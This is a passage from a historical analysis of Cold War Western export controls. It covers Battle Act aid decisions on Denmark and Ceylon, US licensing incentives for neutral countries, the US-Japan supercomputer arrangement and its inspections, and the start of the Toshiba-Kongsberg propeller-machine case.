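On 28 June, Secretary of State Dean Acheson met the Danish foreign minister, Ole Bjørn Kraft, in London. According to telegrams in the Truman Library's *Ministerial Meetings in London, June 1952*, Acheson privately told Kraft he believed Harriman would have to end aid if Denmark delivered the tanker in the next few days. He added that even a short delay would give the Americans a chance to look for another solution. Kraft replied that the ship had passed its trials, that parliament was not in session to pass a special law, and that the government had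 no other legal means of stopping the delivery. He said Denmark's defence policy would collapse if aid ended. He was also confident that other NATO countries would support an exception, given how CoCom had treated earlier contracts.

The yard delivered the 13,000-ton *Apsheron* on 7 July. On 25 July Truman told Congress in a letter that aid would continue (Truman Library, 1952). He rejected the Danish argument that the contract had to come first, because the Soviet threat overrode it. But he noted that Denmark controlled the exit from the Baltic, through which Soviet submarines would have to pass in a war, and had jurisdiction over Greenland, where the United States had air bases. Denmark also supplied much of NATO's ground force in northern Europe and could not do so without American help. Its export controls were otherwise sound, he wrote, and cutting off aid would divide the alliance,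 as Moscow wanted.

Truman also argued that ending aid would increase strategic trade with the bloc. Denmark needed coal and potash from the East, and American aid reduced how much it had to buy there. Without the aid, it would buy more and have to export more in return. Ships and ship repairs were its best exports to offer, so Soviet negotiators could demand more tankers.

There was good evidence for this. In December 1951 Denmark had asked Washington to approve the sale of another tanker to Poland in return for coal. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1951) reported that the American embassy in Copenhagen saw much more American aid as the only alternative. But the argument protected any ally that needed imports from the bloc, and Truman used it again that December for Britain, France and Italy.

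The State Department tried to stop the second tanker. According to a note in the Truman Library, Acheson told Harriman on 17 July that the government would work to prevent the Danes even from laying its keel. A year later Denmark still intended to deliver it. By then the Danish Social Democrats had also come out against stationing American fighter aircraft in Denmark, as the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* noted in *Denmark and N.A.T.O.* (1953). Truman had listed Denmark's willingness to reconsider foreign bases among his reasons for continuing aid. Denmark delivered the tanker *Tuapse*, evidently the second ship, to the Soviet Union in 1953 over American protests, according to Time's *Formosa Troubled Waters*.

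### Eight decisions to continue aid

The Danish case was the third of its kind. In April 1952 Truman had continued aid to the Netherlands after it let oil drilling equipment go to Poland, and in June he had done the same for Italy after a grinding machine went to Romania. The goods in the three cases were worth $3.3 million, and the tanker must have accounted for most of that. In December he continued aid to Britain, France and Italy after they shipped another $2.5 million of listed goods, including machine tools, ball bearings and rolling mill equipment.

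All these shipments fulfilled what officials called prior commitments, made before the embargo took effect. Truman explained in a letter of 30 December, also published by the Truman Library (1952), that Western Europe mainly traded machinery for Eastern raw materials, and machinery took longer to deliver. The bloc had often already sent its timber, grain and coal, and was waiting for goods it had in effect paid for. Some orders were older than the Korean War.

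Truman could have avoided these decisions by reading the act more narrowly. Under the narrower reading, a government "knowingly permits" a shipment when it signs the trade agreement or issues the licence, so permission given before January 1952 would not count. Harriman chose the stricter reading, partly because the narrower one would have made a country's aid depend on the date of a licence. As a result, each such shipment led to a public decision not to punish an ally.

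The December letter argued against punishment on the grounds that ending aid would imperil "a $25 billion investment in Western defense" over $2.5 million of shipments. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the United States had already spent the $25 billion, and what mattered was how much Western defence would lose from then on. Truman's stronger argument was that Britain, France and Italy could not carry their military burdens without further aid.

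President Eisenhower did the same. Time reported that in one decision he continued aid to Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and Britain after about $6 million of shipments. The CFEP Drafting Group recorded that by July 1955 presidents had announced eight decisions to continue aid, covering $17.6 million of goods. The decisions applied to most CoCom members, as well as Austria, Israel and Iran.

This was well under 1 percent of Western Europe's exports to Eastern Europe over the period. The total includes only goods that governments knowingly permitted, not smuggled ones, so the small share does not show that the embargo was tight.

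### Ceylon, the country that lost its aid

The United States did withhold aid from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which sold rubber to China. Ceylon was not a member of the United Nations and had not promised to observe the UN's May 1951 embargo on strategic goods to China. In September 1951 a ship arrived in Colombo to load about 5,800 tons of rubber for China. The American ambassador, Satterthwaite (1951), estimated in a telegram to Washington that Ceylon might collect more in tax on the profits from this one shipment than the United States planned to give it in aid for the whole year. But he thought nationalism and fear of damaging the local rubber market motivated the government more than greed did.

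The United States ended aid to Ceylon in October 1951 under the Kem Amendment, which the Battle Act replaced that month. It then declined to resume aid under Title II. The sum was small; Time's *Ceylon Rubber Rice* mentions $500,000 in cancelled technical aid.

The United States also offered to buy Ceylon's rubber. *Memorandum by M. G. Lyon of the Office of International Trade* (Lyon 1952), a Commerce Department paper, reports that talks went well until Ceylon's prime minister died in March 1952. When a Ceylonese delegation came to Washington in July, the American rubber stockpile was nearly full. *Memorandum of Conversation* (White 1952) records that the remaining money would have paid for only a six-month contract. Ceylon wanted assured sales of about 72,000 tons a year. China was paying on average 37 percent more than the Singapore price. In August 1952 China took 39 percent of Ceylon's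 rubber exports, whereas the entire Soviet bloc had taken less than 1 percent before 1951.

American officials also put pressure on Ceylon by refusing to license exports of sulphur, which it urgently needed to dust its deteriorating rubber trees. Britain then shipped 500 tons despite American objections. France followed, citing the British licences, and Italy licensed 2,000 tons. Most of this sulphur had probably come from the United States originally. Lyon believed that Ceylon had been close to accepting controls until the British sulphur arrived. He had reason to defend his office's policy, but the case does show that withholding supplies as a penalty is itself an export control, and that it fails if other suppliers will not take part.

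In December 1952 Ceylon and China signed a five-year agreement to exchange rubber for rice, which Mallikaaratchi (2012) describes as a bold step for a government that then favoured the West. China had offered to buy up to 50,000 tons of rubber a year and sell 200,000 tons of rice. Time's *Blockade* reported that Ceylon had asked the United States for $50 million of extra aid in return for selling its rubber to Americans instead. Britain never protested formally. A minister told Parliament that the British government appreciated Ceylon's urgent need for rice (Hansard, 1953).

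Washington settled for much less in 1956. The pact was worth about $10 million a year to Ceylon, and the prime minister told the American ambassador that trying to abandon it would end his career. But he was willing to limit rubber shipments to 50,000 tons a year, about 2,000 tons less than Ceylon was shipping, and to embargo other strategic goods. Crowe (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Ceylon to the Department of State*, thought a good aid programme might persuade Ceylon not to renew the pact in 1957. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Ceylon* (1956), the State Department offered about $5 million and agreed to announce that Ceylon was cooperating under the Battle Act.

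Crowe was too hopeful. The barter was still running in 1964, according to the CIA's *Increased Chinese Communist Aid to Ceylon*.

Denmark kept its aid after shipping goods on the stricter list, while Ceylon lost its aid for shipping goods on the milder one. The difference is easier to explain by each country's usefulness to the United States than by what it had sold. Washington had little to lose by cutting off Ceylon, so it could carry out the threat, but the aid was too small to outweigh China's offer. The aid to NATO members was large enough to matter to them, which also made Washington unwilling to stop it.

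Refusing aid to Ceylon may still have been useful as a warning. Indonesia was observing the embargo on rubber to China, and Lyon feared that Indonesia would stop if Ceylon kept selling freely.

### How the leverage shrank

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* compares American aid to Western Europe with Western Europe's trade with the East. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and trade means exports plus imports.

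| Year | US economic aid | US military aid | Trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6,276 | none | 1,844 |
| 1950 | 3,819 | 37 | 1,466 |
| 1951 | 2,268 | 605 | 1,756 |
| 1952 | 1,349 | 1,014 | 1,738 |
| 1953 | 1,265 | 2,867 | 1,700 |
| 1954 | 637 | 2,226 | 2,013 |
| 1955 | 464 | 1,541 | 2,458 |

Economic aid had fallen below trade by 1952, the year the embargo took effect. Total aid exceeded trade until 1955, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* treats this later change as the point when the balance shifted. But from 1953 most of the aid was military, and stopping it would have left NATO's own forces short of equipment. The threat therefore became less believable even while total aid was still large.

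The comparison also makes the allies look more independent than they were. A dollar of aid was close to a gift, while a dollar of trade was worth only the profit or saving it brought over the next best deal. The act also covered only trade in listed goods, not all trade with the East. The harder question for a government was whether it would lose the rest of that trade if it refused to deal in the listed goods.

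Threatening to cut off aid could make allies comply. In the summer of 1954, during talks on a new trade agreement with Denmark, the Soviet Union demanded tankers. Denmark refused and the talks collapsed, as the Danish historians Rostgaard and Rüdiger recount in *H.C. Hansen og handelsforhandlingerne i Moskva 1956*.

### An empty threat or a deterrent?

The threat to cut off aid was arguably empty, because every decision to continue aid was public and the reasons applied to almost any NATO member. As in the penalty calculation from the first section, even a huge penalty does not deter a government that does not expect to incur it. Acheson had warned Kraft that Harriman would have to end aid, but four weeks later Harriman recommended continuing it. Denmark then delivered a second tanker.

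*Multilateral Export Control Policy* adds that Washington used CoCom's exceptions procedure to avoid imposing its own sanctions. If CoCom had approved a sale, the President could cite the approval as a reason to continue aid. The fact that aid continued therefore reflects American policy and cannot show that allies obeyed the law.

But most of the shipments for which presidents waived the aid cutoff came from old contracts, which suggests that the threat helped prevent new ones. When Washington asked Western European governments to freeze their prior commitments for a joint review, they agreed to drop about a quarter of them, even though these were firm contracts, the hardest kind to cancel. The CFEP Drafting Group thought that talks held under the act's threat, along with prior consultation in CoCom, had helped keep embargoed goods out of new trade agreements. Some countries outside CoCom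 improved their controls after American officials discussed individual cases with them. Truman also reported that no aid recipient was known to have shipped arms or atomic energy materials, for which he could not waive the cutoff, although probably few allies wanted to sell those to Moscow.

Denmark's refusal in 1954 fits this reading best. Denmark disliked the embargo and wanted the trade agreement, but it let the talks fail rather than promise tankers. Rostgaard and Rüdiger write that no responsible Danish politician would have dreamed of breaking CoCom's rules then. They do not say that fear of losing American aid was the reason, and loyalty to NATO could also explain the refusal.

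Other explanations fit the general pattern too. Most deliveries under the old contracts were due by 1954, so those contracts were ending anyway. The Korean War had made European governments more willing to treat machinery as strategic, and the list became much shorter in August 1954, so there was less to violate. Low trade with the East is not good evidence that the threat worked either. In *East-West Trade Trends* (1954), the Foreign Operations Administration, which then ran the Battle Act, blamed Soviet policy for most of the decline. Before the Second World War, the countries of the bloc had done less than 10 percent of their foreign trade with one another, and by 1953 they did more than 75 percent. The agency had a political interest in blaming Moscow, but a change that large would have reduced trade with the West however strict the embargo was.

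Allied governments were probably swayed less by the prospect of losing aid than by the trouble that came before a waiver. A government with a questionable sale could expect weeks of American pressure, a presidential letter to six committees and an entry in a published report naming the country, the goods and their value. These modest consequences could change a decision about a new contract, when the government had not yet promised anything, but they were seldom enough to make it break an existing one.

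The threat of losing aid was also not enough to make Denmark comply in 1956. The Danish prime minister, H.C. Hansen, went to Moscow that March. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Denmark to agree in principle to supply a tanker, mainly for reasons of prestige. Hansen promised a tanker or, if that proved impossible, two freighters with a speed of 17 to 18 knots, though the United States wanted CoCom to set the limit at about 15 knots. Denmark had not consulted CoCom, and the other members were furious. The Danes answered that an agreement was an agreement and exported the freighters. Rostgaard and Rüdiger think CoCom would never have allowed the sale if Denmark had followed the normal procedure.

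### Were the allies coerced?

In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued that American pressure, above all the threat to cut off aid, had forced Western Europe into the embargo. The aid and trade figures above come from his book. Milward (2002), in *The Economic Cold War*, calls it the first attempt at a comprehensive study but thinks its title is exaggerated, because the book covers only one instrument of policy.

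Later scholars gave the Europeans a larger role. Michael Mastanduno, who co-wrote *Hard Then, Harder Now*, has argued that Washington mostly bargained with its allies and that they shared some of its aims. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, points out that governments convinced the Kremlin was bent on expansion should logically have ended all trade with it. Western Europeans did not, probably because they feared the political and economic repercussions. They accepted the aim of weakening Soviet military power but kept the embargo narrow.

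Adler-Karlsson wrote before the archives opened. He believed, for example, that Finland's ties to Moscow made any cooperation with CoCom unthinkable. In *No room for neutrality?*, Jensen-Eriksen (2019) found that Finnish officials had quietly helped the Americans stop re-exports of Western goods, although Finland kept selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union.

Jensen-Eriksen's evidence from the neutral countries supports part of the coercion argument. In 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports but would not go much further. The United States then delayed and limited sales of strategic materials to Sweden, and by June 1951 the Swedes had also given assurances about their own exports. Switzerland made a similar agreement that July, after Washington had blocked many of its purchases. This pressure was easier to use than the Battle Act because officials could hold back a few shipments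 and release them when the other government made concessions, without ending a whole aid programme or weakening NATO. Jensen-Eriksen does not think fear of retaliation explains all the cooperation, because many of these governments also saw the Soviet Union as a threat.

The timing suggests that coercion was not the main reason the NATO allies complied. If aid had determined how strict the embargo was, the allies should have won a shorter list only after aid had dwindled. They won it in August 1954, a year in which American aid to Western Europe was still almost $2.9 billion. Britain had also adopted its own controls before the United States did, as Truman told Congress in 1952. CoCom lasted for decades after the United States had lost the leverage that aid gave it, and in 1979 officials in Western Europe and Japan still considered CoCom useful.

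## How were licences used to win cooperation and supervise exported computers?

By the 1980s the United States had little aid left to withhold from Western Europe, but firms there still wanted American computers, chips and instruments. Many of these products needed an American licence even when the buyer was in a friendly country. European companies complained that answers rarely came within two months and that six-month delays were frequent, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* on visits in early 1986. Congress used this burden to bargain, offering quicker licensing to countries with good export controls of their own. For the most powerful computers, American officials also gave the buyer of each machine duties that continued after delivery.

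### Quicker licences for countries that matched CoCom

American regulations had two main kinds of licence. An exporter had to apply for a validated licence and wait for an answer. A general licence was a standing permission, so the exporter only had to check that the shipment met its conditions. Moving a product from a validated licence to a general licence removed the wait.

In 1985 Congress created a general licence called G-COM for less sensitive goods going to CoCom members. As the National Academies explained, CoCom already let each member sell these goods to the Soviet bloc at its own discretion, so American approval for a sale to Belgium protected very little. Arnold & Porter's *Briefing Materials on U.S. Export Controls* (1985), a law firm's guide for exporters, cites the Commerce Department's estimate that G-COM would remove the need for 15,000 to 25,000 individual licences a year.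 For most other exports to members, the department now had 15 working days to decide, or 30 if it told the applicant that it needed more time. If it missed the deadline, the exporter could ship without its decision.

Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act extended this treatment to countries outside CoCom. Under the U.S. Code's *National security controls* (2015), a country qualified if it agreed with the United States on export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. The Commerce Department then had to treat exports to that country like exports to a CoCom member, so a neutral government could gain the licensing benefits of membership without joining.

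CoCom had named five elements of an effective control programme, and American officials used them to judge whether a country's controls were comparable. A government had to:

1. issue acceptable import certificates and delivery verifications;
2. control re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries;
3. control its own industry's exports of listed goods;
4. cooperate in checks on buyers before licensing and after shipment;
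5. cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit.

The National Academies reported in 1991 that officials promised to grant the benefits in stages as a country put these elements into practice. The third element was especially awkward for neutral states because it meant restricting their own products at the request of one side in the Cold War.

### What the neutral countries did and received

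Some traders set up companies in Sweden solely to re-export Western technology to the Warsaw Pact. Few Swedish laws applied to them, and well-publicised cases, such as the diversion of VAX 11/780 computers, embarrassed the government. In 1982 Sweden began issuing end-use certificates for sensitive American computers. Its officials inspected the buyer's premises before a licence was granted and returned every 12 months. The National Academies noted that the Soviet Union criticised Sweden for "catering" to the Americans.

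Austria helped without adopting CoCom's list. Under a law of late 1984, it applied the country of origin's restrictions to each product. An American machine that needed US permission to go from Austria to Czechoslovakia also needed an Austrian licence. Austria restricted its own goods only to prevent shortages or price swings, so in 1986 it did not meet the third element. Austrian customs officers were also reluctant to seize goods passing through bonded zones. They could act on mislabelled shipments but lacked the staff to find them without a tip.

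Switzerland handled 20,000 licence applications in 1989, fewer than 2,000 of them for the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe. When an export contained foreign goods or parts, it gave other governments copies of the Swiss licences, known as "Swiss blues". The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which cover a second round of visits in 1990, record that the United States asked for the most copies. American officials could use them to trace components after they reached Switzerland. Swiss officials admitted to past diversions but thought new ones unlikely.

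The National Academies published the dates on which the US government announced each benefit. By December 1990 the position was as follows.

| Benefit | Austria | Finland | Singapore | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General licence for less sensitive goods (G-COM) | Dec 1987 | Aug 1987 | Oct 1987 | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
| General licence for sales to government agencies | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | Oct 1987 | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
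| General licence for sales to state-controlled bodies | – | Nov 1988 | – | Jul 1987 | Aug 1987 |
| Decision within 15 days, or 30 with an extension | Mar 1988 | Aug 1987 | – | – | Aug 1987 |
| Re-export of some goods to China without US approval | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | – | – | Aug 1987 |
| More advanced goods under distribution licences | – | Nov 1988 | – | – | Jun 1986 |
| General licence for goods that CoCom did not fully review | – | Jul 1989 | – | – | Jul 1989 |
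| Re-export to CoCom countries without US approval | – | Jul 1989 | – | – | Jul 1989 |

The National Academies thought that only the benefits in the last four rows were worth much. Finland and Switzerland had all of these, while Sweden and Singapore had none. American officials expected to give them all to Austria soon.

South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989. American officials planned to grant two benefits in late 1990 and to hold back the rest until Korea carried out the agreement. National Academies visitors to Korea and Taiwan in February 1990 heard about well-developed plans for export controls but saw little sign that anyone was implementing them. Their hosts also insisted that local industry made nothing sophisticated enough to control. The visitors found personal computers on CoCom's list for sale nearly everywhere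 they went in the region.

An agreement with one country could not stop goods from passing through its neighbour. Hong Kong, then a British colony, followed all of CoCom's rules and had 300 officers checking strategic goods. From 1985 to 1989 it brought 103 prosecutions, many over computers sent to nearby Macao. Portugal, a CoCom member, administered Macao, but the territory had no export controls and an open border with China.

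### Did the rewards change anyone's behaviour?

Lighter licensing cannot explain Sweden's inspections, set up in 1982, or Austria's law, passed in 1984, because Congress had not yet offered it to countries outside CoCom. Bad publicity and the fear of losing access to American technology probably mattered more. Lighter licensing may still have encouraged later steps, such as South Korea's agreement, but it had several weaknesses.

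Only the United States had much to offer in return for cooperation. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted dual-use exports to friendly countries, so they had few restrictions to lift as a reward. CoCom also did not penalise countries that refused to cooperate. Some members were reluctant to negotiate with outside countries at all because they disliked asking them to control re-exports. The United States largely accepted this, partly because it doubted that its partners would insist on all five elements.

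The United States also reduced the value of its own rewards when it relaxed licensing for non-communist countries in general. In 1988 Congress expanded a general licence for these countries to cover almost everything that G-COM covered. Sweden had received G-COM in July 1987, but about a year later countries that had made no commitments could import most of the same goods just as easily.

The 1988 law also offered a much larger reward by removing the licence requirement, with limited exceptions, for exports to countries with effective export controls. The Commerce Department had three months to decide which CoCom members and section 5(k) partners qualified. It had to consider their penalties, technical expertise, enforcement officers, shipping documents and exchange of information about violations. It was to review its list of qualifying countries every year and could remove a country whose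 controls deteriorated. By 1991 it had not certified any country, even within CoCom. Certifying a country would have ended most licensing for it at once, and officials may have preferred to keep something to bargain with.

### Freedom to resell in return for audits

The United States made a similar exchange with firms through the distribution licence, which let an American exporter send unlimited quantities of approved products to foreign distributors for two years. The distributors could resell them within an agreed territory without seeking US approval for each sale. American officials worried that illicit traders would buy from these distributors, so in January 1984 they proposed stricter rules. More than 250 companies and several foreign governments objected.

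Under the milder rules of May 1985, distributors had to screen customers against a list of banned traders and a profile of suspicious buyers. They also had to train staff, keep records and check their own compliance. Arnold & Porter told its clients that the Commerce Department intended eventually to audit 100 companies a year, including foreign ones.

European firms and governments disliked the audits, which brought American officials into private companies abroad. In 1986, France was preparing its own distribution licence, under which French officials could carry out audits for the United States. This would have given the US government the information it wanted without American inspectors visiting French firms.

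### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time, built for large scientific calculations. Engineers used these machines to forecast weather and design aircraft, but also to design nuclear weapons and hunt submarines. Cray Research, an American company, began selling them in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s Japanese firms could make them too, so the United States could no longer control the supply alone.

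The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of formerly secret papers, records that on 16 March 1984 a US interagency group decided to seek an agreement with Japan, then the only other manufacturer of supercomputers. The group wanted to keep the machines out of communist countries, but it also worried about their use elsewhere. A Soviet scientist who used one abroad could learn how it worked or run a military program on it.

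Japan agreed that both countries would sell supercomputers abroad only if the buyer denied access to nationals of the countries CoCom targeted, including China. By August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to enforce the same rule at home. West Germany was also part of the arrangement, whose existence was still classified.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the arrangement as an early attempt to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The secret papers of 1984 and 1985 are mostly about keeping Soviet-bloc and Chinese users away from the computers, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons became the main purpose later.

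Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the controls worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. Manufacturers built few supercomputers, and the machines were so large that they were hard to smuggle and hard to keep running without prolonged help from the supplier. However, American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the sales rules less strictly and let its firms sell in markets closed to American firms.

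### Could Soviet-bloc scientists use American supercomputers?

The United States had asked foreign buyers to accept a condition that it did not apply at home. Scientists from communist countries had used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, which some officials thought was enough for significant military work. Outside the Defense Department, there were 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide. Of the 65 in the United States, 29 were at government sites, six were at universities and 30 were in private hands. Any customer could rent time on two of the private machines, and the National Science Foundation was about to fund four more university centres.

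When Japanese officials asked about this, the American negotiators promised to act soon. In August 1985 the State Department asked other agencies to choose among three policies for university and private machines.

One option was a complete ban, which the government would enforce by refusing or restricting visas. It matched the condition on foreign sales, affected few people and spared universities from policing it. But it would end harmless scientific projects, and communist governments might retaliate against American scientists. It would work less well at companies that rented out computing time, because they knew less about their customers than universities knew about their users.

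Another option was a ban with exceptions that the government would approve case by case. Some universities would find this easier to accept, but officials would have to review every request, and the centres would still have to enforce the conditions.

Under the most permissive policy, centres could run approved programs for Soviet-bloc scientists under supervision. Officials thought these users would probably avoid military work if they expected someone to be watching. But the supervisors, probably the centres' managers, would have had to recognise a weapons calculation in a program presented as basic science. The State Department also warned that the United States could not keep demanding full restrictions from foreign buyers if it allowed easy access at home.

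At a meeting on 12 August, every agency except the Energy Department and the White House science office supported a complete ban for government machines. Those two said that nobody had briefed them on the threat, although the Energy Department had helped negotiate the arrangement with Japan. The group treated the new university centres like private machines and sent a team to discuss access with several universities. The team's opening proposal was to be a complete ban, and the group planned to revisit the question in September.

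The meeting also considered voluntary security rules for the centres. One would have required physical security at every remote terminal used to reach a supercomputer. The National Science Foundation replied that there were too many terminals to secure, and suggested better protection on the smaller computers that connected users to the main machine. The other agencies asked the specialists to reconsider. The agencies were facing an early version of a problem with rented AI computing, where officials may know exactly where a machine is but not who is using it.

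### The conditions of 1991

By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and Washington worried more about new nuclear powers. The United States and Japan revised their arrangement in June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as one capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Mtops measures the peak speed a machine's design allows, and real programs usually run slower.

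The strict rules applied to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments agreed on three things:

- They would consult each other before each supercomputer export to such a country.
- They would require strict safeguards against misuse.
- They might refuse some applications, depending on the destination and circumstances.

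The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* listed the new restrictions at the site:

- security personnel would monitor the computer constantly;
- inspectors would examine programs and other software and audit the computer's activity;
- certain people could not use the computer, or could use it only within limits;
- only some types of program could run on it.

Suppose an American company wanted to sell a 1,000-Mtops machine to the weather service of a country outside the treaty. The American government would first consult the Japanese government, which made it harder for a Japanese company to win the order by offering easier terms. If the sale went ahead, guards would make it difficult to move the machine or let strangers in, but they could not tell whether a meteorologist at the keyboard was calculating rainfall or the shock wave in a warhead. Inspectors examined the programs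 to catch such misuse, so they had to understand the calculations.

These duties went further and cost more than CoCom's import certificates and delivery verifications, which covered a product only until it arrived. British officials discussing exports to Eastern Europe told the National Academies in 1990 that checks on end use would have to continue for the lifetime of the equipment. They doubted that such schemes were worth the money and feared that the checks would extend American authority further into other countries. Those checks might have covered a great many products. The expense was easier to justify for a few very large machines, as it may be for large clusters of AI chips today.

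In 1991 the American and Russian academies of sciences proposed a similar arrangement for Russia, in which US officials would monitor detailed logs of how Russians used imported American computers. The aim was to permit more sales while still detecting military use.

Exporters had reason to welcome the 1991 agreement, although the *Los Angeles Times* presented it as a tightening of controls. Fitzwater said it would simplify sales to many friendly countries, and most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. Johnston calls it a liberalisation that at first pleased manufacturers.

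### Why the controls loosened

By 1993 workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, were reaching 195 Mtops. Rules written for a few room-sized computers could now cover a product that companies sold in large numbers. An American industry association also complained that a customer could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer "like a Lego set" by fitting faster processors.

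Customers could also use software and a network to link many ordinary computers into a cluster. Ten machines of 1,900 Mtops each would all fall below a limit of 2,000, but their combined theoretical speed would be 19,000. The cluster would be slower in practice, because its computers would spend time exchanging data and some problems are hard to divide among separate machines. But many problems divide well enough, and a licensing officer who assessed each machine separately would find none above the limit.

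In the autumn of 1993 the Clinton administration raised the American definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 Mtops. Computer companies had lobbied for the change during the 1992 election campaign. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan protested that the United States had acted alone, and accepted a threshold of only 1,500. By 1995 the United States wanted a much higher threshold and was pressing Japan to agree.

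*Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995), written for the US Information Agency, reported American companies' claim that Japan was resisting looser controls to protect its own manufacturers from stronger competitors. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an article for Japanese newspaper readers by a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, urged Japan to hold firm for its own security. It quoted a July State Department memo that proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted looser controls. According to the memo, the arrangement might not be worth keeping if the threshold rose so high that American companies made nearly all the machines above it, which would have left Japan with little to control.

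This reversed the usual roles, because the leading state was pressing its ally to sell more freely. American companies had the stronger product, so a higher threshold would open more sales to them than to their Japanese rivals. In December 1995 William Reinsch, a senior Commerce Department official, said that talks with Japan had "successfully concluded" and that the new American policy would go ahead. Officials would not say whether Japan had adopted the same limits, so it is unclear how far the pressure worked.

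The new American rules of January 1996 sorted countries into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Rule for computer exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Australia | No individual licence |
| 2 | South America, South Africa, parts of Eastern Europe | Licence above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 2,000 Mtops for military users and 7,000 for everyone else |
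| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Licence required, with refusal expected |

An exporter could now sell a fairly powerful computer in group 3 without a licence if it believed the buyer was civilian. One American official who opposed the change told the Wisconsin Project that there was no real way to tell civilian from military buyers in China or Russia.

After Washington had refused several exports, Arzamas-16, a Russian laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of talks it settled for their transfer to a new commercial centre in the same city. In 1997, a military research institute in Changsha, China, obtained a Sun Microsystems computer, allegedly from a Hong Kong distributor that had no licence. That computer was returned to the United States.

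Even so, the thresholds kept rising. The limit for civilian buyers in group 3 rose from 7,000 Mtops in 1996 to 12,300 in 2000, and in 2002 the limit for the group reached 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 figure. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. President Clinton had said in January 2001 that he favoured ending these controls because they no longer relied on a meaningful measure, but he kept them because the law required it.

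### Checks after delivery

In November 1997, Congress passed the defence act for 1998 after reports of American computers in Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a group 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments each had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. American officials had to check each computer after it arrived. The President could raise the notification threshold, but only six months after justifying the increase to Congress.

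China allowed no visits to check on exported computers until 1998, when it signed an agreement on their terms. Critics called the visits that followed erratic and incomplete. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese resistance still prevented officials from verifying where the computers were and how they were being used. The Clinton administration agreed that it needed access but thought it wasteful to visit every site regardless of who the user was or how often officials had already been there. It also said that no country would accept unannounced visits.

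The act's fixed limit of 2,000 Mtops made the problem worse. As ordinary computers became faster, more of them exceeded it and had to be inspected. Congress partly fixed this in 1999 by tying the checks to the limit for notifications, which the President could raise. But in January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were still outstanding. Some were for computers too slow to need controls any longer. Garcia also said Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

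The backlog is weak evidence of diversion, since many of the unchecked machines may have been in ordinary offices. The refusals are more worrying because they concerned the computers that most needed checking. Even on a successful visit, officials learned only where a machine was and what its owner was willing to demonstrate that day, which was less than they could have learned from the constant monitoring and program audits of 1991.

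The Cox committee had proposed making future computer sales to China depend on access for inspections. If China did not cooperate, the United States would lower the speed limits on exported computers and refuse some licences. But Washington raised the limits several times between 1999 and 2002, so China could buy computers more easily while still refusing some inspections. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements for notification and checks.

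## What happened when firms in Japan and Norway broke the rules?

Export licensing relies on exporters to describe their products truthfully. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk agreed to supply the Soviet Union with machines for cutting ship propellers, and both lied to their governments about what the machines could do. The sale stayed secret for more than four years. When it became public in 1987, Toshiba came close to losing its American market.

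### The Soviet order

In the autumn of 1979, Soviet trade officials asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. The firm's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, brought in Toshiba Machine (Wicken, 1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*). Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, could cut propellers up to 11 metres across and could move in nine axes at once.

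Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it also traded with Vietnam, so the large trading house C. Itoh handled the export. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had wanted to avoid suspicion, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989).

Such a machine needs a numerical controller, the computer that guides the cutting tool. The Soviet buyers asked for Kongsberg's controllers and told both companies that they wanted better equipment than CoCom allowed. CoCom's rules permitted controllers that guided two axes at once, and a government could license controllers that guided three. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981.

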